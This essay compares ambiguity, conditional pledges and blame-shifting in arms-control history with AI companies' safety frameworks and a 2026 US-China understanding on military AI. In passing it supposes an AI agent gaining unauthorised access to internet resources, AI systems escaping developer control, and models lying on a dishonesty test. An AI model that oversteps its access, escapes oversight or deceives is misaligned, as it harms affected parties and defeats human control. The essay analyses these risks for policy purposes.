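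If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, as the paper implies, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. Commanders have little use for a weapon they can't stop and that may attack their own troops, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The proposed ban also covered only the use of such weapons, so China could continue to develop and produce them. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, called this strategic ambiguity. She noted that on the day of the announcement, China's air force had published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

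The definition itself was quite clear, however. People were misled because "fully autonomous weapons" means something different in a technical paper from what it usually means in a short announcement. Only those who had read the paper, not just the headline, knew what China was offering.

A narrow ban can still be worth having. In 1995, parties to the same UN convention banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but no other military lasers. Manufacturers were already working on these weapons, so the ban changed what armies could buy. China's 2018 definition would have no such effect unless someone can name a real weapon it would prohibit. In 2022, China clarified its position by distinguishing "unacceptable" weapons, with much the same five characteristics as in 2018, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. Most of the difficult cases fell into the second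 group.

### "Control" and "judgment"

There is a similar dispute over how to describe what humans must do. Many countries and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 promoted from 2013. American policy, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

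A naval gun may detect incoming missiles and fire at them within seconds. A captain who knows the gun and decides that the situation is dangerous enough to switch it on has exercised judgment. The captain may also have control if that means being able to watch the gun and switch it off, but not if it means approving each shot. The words "meaningful" and "appropriate" do not resolve this ambiguity, because neither specifies how much judgment or control is required.

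American officials defended their wording in 2018 by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that a self-guided weapon can carry out a commander's intention better than one aimed by hand. But a government can describe almost any level of judgment as appropriate, so this wording limits it less. By 2025 the UN experts' draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which included the noun each side preferred. Delegates could then continue with other parts of the draft, and their argument shifted to what a given context requires.

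The same uncertainty affects the understanding on military AI that President Trump and President Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in more than one way in a single television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and software then chose each target without asking anyone, the attack would break the first rule but not the second.

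According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but without a text nobody can tell which of his descriptions matches the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

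### The thresholds in the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

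How firmly this commits a company to stopping depends on the words "severe", "adequately" and "intolerable", which the signatories left each company to define. They had good reasons to do so, since they came from several continents, built different products and had no accepted way to measure the risks. If they had insisted on a common threshold in 2024, they would probably have signed nothing. They also set a deadline for defining the terms and said that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

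Some companies filled the gap better than others. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft just before the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months, but did not release it until August. One of its criteria for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on a particular test. The threshold is clear and anyone can check it, but it is very lenient, and it is hard to see why a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases should pass.

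OpenAI's framework of April 2025 went into more detail but still needed interpretation. It treated a model as high-risk if the model could give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If 5 per cent of novices succeeded without the model and 10 per cent with it, one evaluator could call the help meaningful because the success rate doubled, while another could disagree because 90 per cent still failed. Both evaluators could be honest, but the second one's judgment would let the company release the model with fewer safeguards.

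*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, but the scores suggest that most companies had not decided what counted as an "intolerable" risk.

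A dispute over Google shows how hard a breach is to prove. In March 2025, the company released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public and called the release experimental. It published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The signatories had promised to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments. The complaint was reasonable given the purpose of that promise, since the public was already using the model. But Google could deny a breach because the text set no deadline for publishing safety test results and nobody had the authority to rule on its meaning.

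### When to leave a gap

The most successful ambiguity in texts agreed between Washington and Beijing concerns Taiwan. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered the island part of one China. It said it did not challenge that position, but did not say it agreed. When the two governments established diplomatic relations in 1979, their joint communiqué used "acknowledges" in English and a Chinese verb that can also mean "recognises".

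This was constructive ambiguity, because each government knew that the other disagreed. It worked because it let them exchange ambassadors and trade without deciding who owned Taiwan. It also postponed the dispute, which is now among the most dangerous between them. The postponement was still valuable, since they have not fought over the island in more than half a century, though that is partly because of military deterrence.

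Ambiguity is much riskier when it concerns the conduct that an agreement is supposed to limit. The ABM Treaty's wording about future technology caused serious trouble only when one party wanted to test a laser in space. Such a question would become urgent much sooner for AI companies. If they agree to slow "major" training runs without defining "major", they may have to interpret the word within weeks, with billions of dollars at stake.

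The parties could still sign a text with a gap in it if they agreed on when they would fill the gap and who would decide if they could not. The Seoul signatories agreed on when, but not on who would decide. Examples can also help when the parties can't agree on a definition. Two companies that can't define a major training run may be able to agree that one past run was major and another was not, which leaves fewer cases to dispute.

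### The term "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump announced that his administration would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. He disliked "artificial" because it made intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After the summit, the two governments gave different accounts of whether China had adopted the new term.

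| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | White House | The two sides agreed to use "super intelligence" |
| 26 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry | China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American choice of term |
| 19 November | Xinhua, reporting Xi's words to Trump | "AI" should remain under human control |

Trump himself claimed less than his staff did, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied this. English versions of the ministry's reply differ slightly. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), China "respects their choice of the term", while in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial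 intelligence'* it respects "the phrase used by the US side". Both versions treat the term as Washington's own. If Xi had agreed to a common term, the ministry could easily have confirmed it.

Chinese officials also kept using the term "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, their account of the summit described a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua was still writing "AI" in November. The evidence suggests that Beijing did not adopt "super intelligence". The ministry may have chosen "respects" to avoid contradicting Trump the day after a state visit, which would be a mild form of strategic ambiguity. Xi may also have made a courteous remark that the Americans took for agreement.

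In May, after an earlier summit in Beijing, it was the White House that adopted Xi's new phrase about "strategic stability", according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). The American version, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington could advertise deals and Beijing a doctrine. So even if China had adopted the term "super intelligence", the two governments might not have agreed on what it covered.

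The dispute over the name looks harmless for now. The US government uses "SI" as a new name for AI in general and the Chinese government says "AI", so both seem to mean the same range of systems. But researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so an official who did not want to report an accident could later argue that an ordinary AI system had caused it and that the channel was only for "SI incidents". Officials could prevent this by agreeing in writing that the two terms mean the same thing, and neither government would have to give anything up.

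The unclear meaning of "incident" is a more serious gap, because officials need to know what the word covers before they can use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese government website and damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's standard but probably not under Chan's.

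On 10 November, Bessent said the channel was for "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That narrows the channel's purpose but doesn't set a threshold. The two governments could move towards one by saying which of the known incidents of 2026 each would have expected the other to report.

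## Conditional acceptance and matching steps

A company can make a clear promise that it may never have to keep. For example, a company that says "We will pause our next training run for three months if our four largest competitors do the same" doesn't have to pause unless all four competitors do.

In a conditional commitment, a company or government announces in advance that it will match a rival's safety step. A rival that is afraid of pausing alone then learns that the other would pause too. Ordinary matching comes after a rival has acted, as when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators.

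Some conditions amount to a refusal. If a company says it will pause once every developer in the world has proved that it has no hidden training runs, it will never have to pause, because nobody can prove that. If the company instead asks that four named competitors show their computing records to an agreed auditor, they could do so within months. A condition is more credible when the parties it names can meet it and others can verify that they have. The company can also add credibility by making the condition easier to meet, for example by offering its own records to the same auditor.

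*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic from Tech Trenches, discusses a June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did too. It calls this a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never slow down. That may be right about the outcome, but it doesn't show bad faith, since a company can sincerely believe that a pause is pointless unless everyone joins. The company would be more candid, though, if it added that it doesn't expect everyone to join.

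### Five companies waiting for one another

Suppose each of five companies will pause once a certain number of the others have paused. That number is the company's threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while another crowd of almost identical people does not.

| Company | Threshold in the first case | Threshold in the second case |
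|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| How many pause if they go in turn | All five | None |
| How many pause if they go together | All five | All five |

In the first case, A pauses without waiting for anyone. B sees one company pausing and joins, C sees two and joins, and so on until all five have paused. In the second case, A is slightly more cautious and wants to see one other company pause first. B is waiting for the same thing, so neither pauses, and C, D and E don't either. An observer would see five companies racing and might conclude that none wanted to pause, even though each would if the other four did.

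Promises that take effect together solve the problem. Each company gives its threshold to an intermediary, who looks for the largest group in which the other members are enough to meet each company's threshold. The whole group then pauses on the same day. In the second case, the group contains all five companies because none requires more than four others to pause.

The method can also work when one company refuses. If E will not pause on any terms, the other four can still go ahead, because each would have three others pausing with it and none needs more than three. But suppose that A, hoping to bargain, claims a threshold of 4 when it would settle for 1. With E out, A's stated condition cannot be met. D needs three others and would have only B and C, so it drops out. C needs two and would then have only B, so it drops out too. None of the four pauses, although all of them would have if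 A had stated its real threshold.

The example assumes that every company has assurance-game preferences. A company with prisoner's-dilemma preferences could cheat after submitting a number that makes it look willing to stop, so someone still has to check that everyone has stopped.

### The 44 states of the test-ban treaty

Many treaties work similarly. Governments ratify them at different times, but nobody's obligations begin until enough have done so. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States, the largest emitter, stayed out, but the protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it.

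The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set a far more demanding condition for entry into force. All 44 listed states, which had nuclear power or research reactors, must ratify it. At the end of 2023, nine of these ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia had ratified in 2000 but had just withdrawn its ratification.

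Britain, Russia and China insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel on the list because a ban without them would have bound the established nuclear powers while allowing other countries to catch up. India objected that the others were trying to coerce it, and refused to sign. In effect, several governments would join only if everyone else did, which allowed the least willing state on the list to block the ban for all the others.

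The treaty has still been useful. Its members built a worldwide monitoring network, and in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. But they cannot demand an inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. A lower threshold for entry into force would have given members that right, although it might have left out the states whose tests worried them most. AI companies would face the same trade-off in deciding whether a slowdown should begin with four of the leading laboratories or wait for all of them, including those in China.

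### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rival governments to begin exchanging steps without any agreement. One government would publicly announce a modest step and when it would take it, and invite its rival to respond with a step of the rival's own choosing. It would then carry out its step on schedule, however the rival answered. The rival would have to be able to verify the step, and the step would have to be small enough that the government could still defend itself if the rival took advantage.

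In what Osgood called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a government starts with a small conciliatory step. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the government takes a few more small steps anyway, since a suspicious rival may dismiss the first as a trick. If the rival exploits the situation, the government resists that move and then returns to the plan.

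In the second case of the five-company example, GRIT would supply the company that is missing, one with a threshold of 0. It also lets the rival choose a reply it can manage. But two governments may disagree about whether a reply is large enough, since there is no agreed way to compare, say, a halt in missile tests with a cut in troops.

President Kennedy tried something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and Moscow stopped jamming American radio broadcasts. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these events as an experiment in GRIT, but it had no control. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments, and they might have reached the treaty without the speech.

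### Three announced steps and who matched them

| Step | What the proposer gave up | What others could see | Who matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests, for almost 19 months | Seismographs could detect all but small explosions | No other nuclear power |
| American withdrawals, 1991 | Ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and those on ships and attack submarines | Very little, since warheads are easy to hide | The Soviet Union, within eight days |
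| American pledge, 2022 | Destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | Debris that radars can track | Dozens of countries, but not Russia, China or India |

Gorbachev began his moratorium on nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said it would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but he extended it several times. The Reagan administration said that Soviet scientists had just finished a busy series of tests, that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. In the summer of 1986, the Soviet Union let American scientists from a private organisation set up seismographs near its main test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the objection about verification but did not address the one about reliability. The United States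 carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratorium would also have served Soviet interests if Washington had matched it, because some of the weapons in Reagan's missile-defence programme depended on nuclear explosions. Still, the moratorium put pressure on Reagan at home. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop paying for most tests, then dropped the demand before the Reykjavik summit. When Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, Congress responded the following year with a nine-month halt, which President Clinton later extended. The offer was much the same as in 1985, but by then the Cold War had ended and the United States had less need for new warheads.

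The withdrawals of 1991 moved much faster. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. Bush asked Gorbachev to do the same but did not make the American withdrawals conditional on his answer. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced similar measures.

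Bush was giving up weapons he no longer needed. The missiles in West Germany had been aimed at a Soviet army that was going home. He had much to gain if the Soviets withdrew their own weapons, because a failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled thousands of warheads spread across the Soviet republics. A treaty would probably have come too late. The two governments had spent nine years on their latest treaty on long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union broke up less than three months after Bush's speech. But moving this quickly meant that neither side could count the other's warheads, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

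The anti-satellite pledge, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced in April 2022, was the easiest of the three to check, because destroying a satellite with a missile leaves debris that can be tracked. A Russian missile had broken up an old satellite the previous November and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and others made the same promise. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging all states to follow, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

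Those numbers overstate the pledge's effect. Only the United States, Russia, China and India had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so the countries that matched the pledge were promising not to do something they had never done. Their promises still make a future test politically harder. The same would be true of an AI safety pledge signed by twenty companies if only four of them built the models it covers.

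In these cases, whether the responder wanted the same thing mattered more than how easily it could verify the other side's actions. Moscow matched the withdrawals even though it could barely verify them, while Washington did not match the test moratorium, which it could monitor quite well. Three famous cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a proposer should base its first step partly on what the rival would be glad to give up.

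Michael Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, found that leaders of countries in long-running rivalries were more likely to lose office if they cooperated with a rival and got nothing back. Leaders who make such offers may already be in political trouble, so the rebuff may not explain all of the difference. But the finding is a good argument for taking small steps. It also suggests that a responder who prefers the present leader to a successor risks losing that leader by not reciprocating.

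### Steps that companies take alone

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anthropic did not wait for a rival to delay training too. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

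Anthropic's delay had one large defect as an Osgood step, because a competitor that wanted to match it could not tell whether it had happened. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original starting date or would see the new one. The same commentary supplies some evidence that the delay was real. In its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators could settle the matter by confirming both dates.

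Amodei does not seem to have suffered the penalty that Colaresi found among political leaders. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the news came out, although some funds had to buy them because an index was adding the company that day.

Competition for staff can also lead rivals to match a step. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, as thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is plausible, though Amodei is describing his own strategy. Thezvi adds that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

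A company or government can also accept only part of a proposal. At the end of July 2025, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, and Meta signed none. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so xAI still had to meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements by other means.

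The code's drafters divided it into separate chapters, so xAI could accept the safety rules without the rest. This also made it easier for a company to leave out whatever it found most burdensome. That is a worthwhile trade-off for a proposer who mainly wants safety measures. xAI's choice also made its objections specific, whereas a company that rejects a whole package can leave it unclear which part it disliked.

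### Escape clauses in company safety policies

A company can also make its own safety rules depend on its rivals. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

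That wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI has recently acted more strictly than the clause might suggest. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own standards, in an autumn when Anthropic released several new models.

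Anthropic changed its policy in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Earlier versions of the policy had qualified that pledge by warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates measures that the company expects to take whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Of the latter it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

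1. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
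3. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly that the models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first two commitments also leave a large gap. If three companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither commitment applies. This could easily happen if the race is as Amodei describes it. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

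The two companies' wordings also differ in what happens when information is missing, as it usually will be.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Keep its own required safeguards | No promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | It may loosen safeguards if a rival is careless | It must delay if needed when it leads clearly or all relevant rivals are careful |
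| If nobody knows what rivals are doing | The safeguards stay | The promise to delay does not apply |

Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of its scenarios applies, and says it will use its best judgment. OpenAI's clause assigns the burden of proof better, because the safeguards stay in force when OpenAI doesn't know enough about a rival.

### Are such clauses justified?

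Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk from all AI developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An escape clause also keeps the company from making a promise that it would break under pressure. It might even discourage rivals from dropping their safeguards to gain an advantage, since they would know that others may do the same.

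But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the unconditional pledge before the pledge had caused it to lose the race. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, weigh the benefit of being more honest about what one company can do against the danger that others will use the change to weaken their own policies. If five companies each promise to be careful once the other four are, they are back in the second case of the example, and each can truthfully say it is waiting for the rest.

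The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk also works better for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model gains little from a second. But each additional system that might escape its developer's control raises the chance of an escape. If two companies each run a system with an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping in a year, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 4 per cent. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax the controls on one's own system.

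Common standards would remove much of the need for these clauses. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for shared thresholds so that caution would not put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Until such standards exist, a company could let an outside body decide whether a rival's conduct has triggered its escape clause, because the company itself gains from invoking the clause. It could also give any relaxation an expiry date, so that the stricter rule would return unless the company showed, with new evidence, that the rival was still releasing unsafe systems.

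## Shifting the blame for failure

If five companies each wait for the others to pause and none does, each can truthfully tell the public that its rivals failed to act. A truthful account of who refused shifts blame only when the speaker hides its own part in the failure or has set its rivals up to refuse.

Suppose company A proposes a three-month pause with short-notice inspections. Company B rejects the inspections and offers a two-month pause with an outside auditor, which A turns down. If A tells reporters that B refused to pause, it leaves out its own refusal of B's offer. The proposals they exchanged would show this. Private papers could also show whether A had prepared to carry out its own offer or had counted on B to refuse. Those papers may stay secret for decades, so outsiders often have to judge by the companies' conduct. A can support its account by publishing B's counteroffer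 next to its own proposal and saying what change would get it to sign.

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep difficult choices off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else or join whichever side is winning. A leader who signs a safety agreement will face complaints from everyone who loses by it, and a leader who refuses to sign risks blame for a later disaster. Leaders can avoid both problems if the public blames a rival for the failure to reach an agreement.

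### An offer worth more when the other side refuses it

*The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) showed how an audience can prevent a deal between two sides that understand each other perfectly. In its model, the US Congress sends the president a bill, which he signs or vetoes. Voters are unsure how extreme his views are. He wants to look moderate, and Congress wants him to look extreme.

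Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, set out a simple version of the model that also works for a safety rule. Let 0 stand for no rule and higher numbers for stricter ones. Government A wants the strictest rule it can get. Government B is either reluctant and wants a strictness of 1, or moderate and wants 4. The public wants a strict rule and thinks B is equally likely to be either, so on average it expects B to want 2.5. A knows that B is reluctant.

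If A proposes a strictness of 8, a moderate B would accept. It prefers a strictness of 4, so it would be equally satisfied with 8 or with the 0 that follows a refusal, but refusing would make it look reluctant. A reluctant B refuses, and the public lowers its estimate of the strictness B wants from 2.5 to 1.

B dislikes this loss of reputation. Suppose it minds losing each point as much as being one point of strictness away from the rule it wants. If B refuses, it loses 1.5 points of reputation and, with no rule, ends up 1 point away from what it wants, for a total loss of 2.5. To avoid that, B would accept a rule as strict as 3.5, provided the public drew no conclusion from its acceptance. A could therefore get a deal at 3.5. But suppose A values each point of reputation B loses as much as 3 points of strictness.

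| A's offer | B's answer | Value of the rule to A | Value to A of B's lost reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Accepts | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 8 | Refuses | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A does better by proposing a strictness of 8, because it gains more from B's refusal than from any rule B would accept. Both governments would have preferred a strictness of 1 to no rule if only the rule itself mattered. If A valued each point of B's reputation at only 2, the refusal would be worth 3 to A, and A would take the deal.

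The public is right that B is reluctant, but B alone did not prevent an agreement, because A could have had one by asking for less.

A gains nothing from this tactic if the public already knows that B is reluctant. It gains most when B has a good reputation to lose, so the model predicts more such offers to responders that the public thinks are moderate. It also predicts more in election years, when politicians care more about their image. But if A cared too much about damaging B's image, it would try to make even a moderate B look reluctant, and the public could no longer learn anything from A's offers.

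Using data from 1956 to 1992, Groseclose and McCarty found that a president's approval fell by about two percentage points after he vetoed a major bill. This fits the model but does not prove that Congress provoked the vetoes on purpose, since it may sometimes have misjudged what the president would sign. Misjudgment is a poor explanation for the 2015 bill to approve the Keystone oil pipeline, which McCarty discussed in *Where do vetoes come from* (The Monkey Cage, 2015). President Obama had plainly threatened to veto it, and Congress had little chance of overriding him.

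Groseclose and McCarty suggested that leaders in international negotiations face similar incentives, but several of the model's assumptions fit rivals less well. The model allows one offer and one answer, while a real responder can make a counteroffer. If B publicly proposed a strictness of 1, A would have to accept it or explain why having no rule was better. The proposer in the model also knows exactly what the responder wants, whereas rival governments and companies usually have to guess.

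Rivals may also lack a shared audience. Congress and the president both answer to American voters, but a Soviet leader lost little at home if Americans thought him extreme. Two AI companies fit the model better because they share regulators, customers and potential recruits. Finally, anyone can read a bill, but rivals often negotiate in private and then give different accounts of the talks.

### Reykjavik

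In January 1986, Gorbachev sent Reagan a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century and published it almost at once. Publishing an offer early lets the proposer describe it to the public before the responder can, and makes a refusal more embarrassing. According to the National Security Archive, the director of the American arms control agency privately called the plan "largely propaganda". But Soviet records in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) show that Gorbachev gave his own negotiators the same goal that October. Even a sincere proposer may want publicity, since it puts pressure on the other side.

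Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the last session they had agreed to halve their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten. They disagreed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile-defence programme. Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of its space-based parts to laboratories. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American text allowed any testing that the ABM Treaty did, but the two governments already disputed what the treaty permitted. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratories" on purpose, and Reagan said they had. Reagan suggested postponing the question to a later summit, but Gorbachev replied that without an answer there would be no package of agreements.

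Each government then tried to persuade the world that the other was at fault. Time's *Forward Spin* counted 44 on-the-record briefings and interviews by three of Reagan's top aides in a week, while Gorbachev sent 15 diplomats to 35 countries. In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan said he had left a generous American offer on the table. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets still hope for N-arms accord* reported that the Soviet news agency blamed "tenacious imperial ambitions" in Washington.

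| Public claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| American officials said that Gorbachev had blocked the deal by demanding a price Reagan would never pay. | Gorbachev insisted on the laboratory limit and refused to postpone it. Reagan refused to accept it. |
| Reagan said that the limit would have killed SDI. | The Soviet text allowed laboratory research, and experts disagreed about whether SDI could survive on that. |
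| Gorbachev said that he had not asked Reagan to give up SDI. | He had not asked for an end to research, but he wanted no tests in space for ten years. |
| An American spokesman said that the United States had never formally proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons. | No American text in the last session did, but Reagan said that he was ready to include all the nuclear weapons they could. |

*Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) quoted the spokesman's denial, which was accurate about the texts but gave a misleading impression of the conversation. Savranskaya and Blanton found no direct contradictions between the American and Soviet transcripts. The two sides told such different stories because each had refused the other's final text and reported only the other's refusal.

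Later events complicate both accounts. On 30 October, the Soviet leadership discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. The laboratory limit was therefore not Moscow's final position, which supports the American complaint that Gorbachev had asked for too much. But in November, Secretary of State George Shultz refused to discuss new Soviet proposals on what the ABM Treaty allowed. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* reports that Soviet spokesmen had meanwhile begun to say that the Americans had misunderstood them at Reykjavik. This let them hint at a concession without admitting that they had changed their minds. Both leaders seem to have wanted an agreement, but neither would accept the other's terms.

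Reagan also mentioned constraints at home. He told Gorbachev that he had pledged not to give up SDI, a constraint he had imposed on himself. World History Commons' *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986) says he also believed that Congress would not fund SDI under the Soviet limit. Congress was unenthusiastic and had just approved only about two thirds of the money he requested. Negotiators who say that a legislature or a board would never agree may be right, but they should be able to say what it would accept and whether they have asked.

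### Whom the public blames

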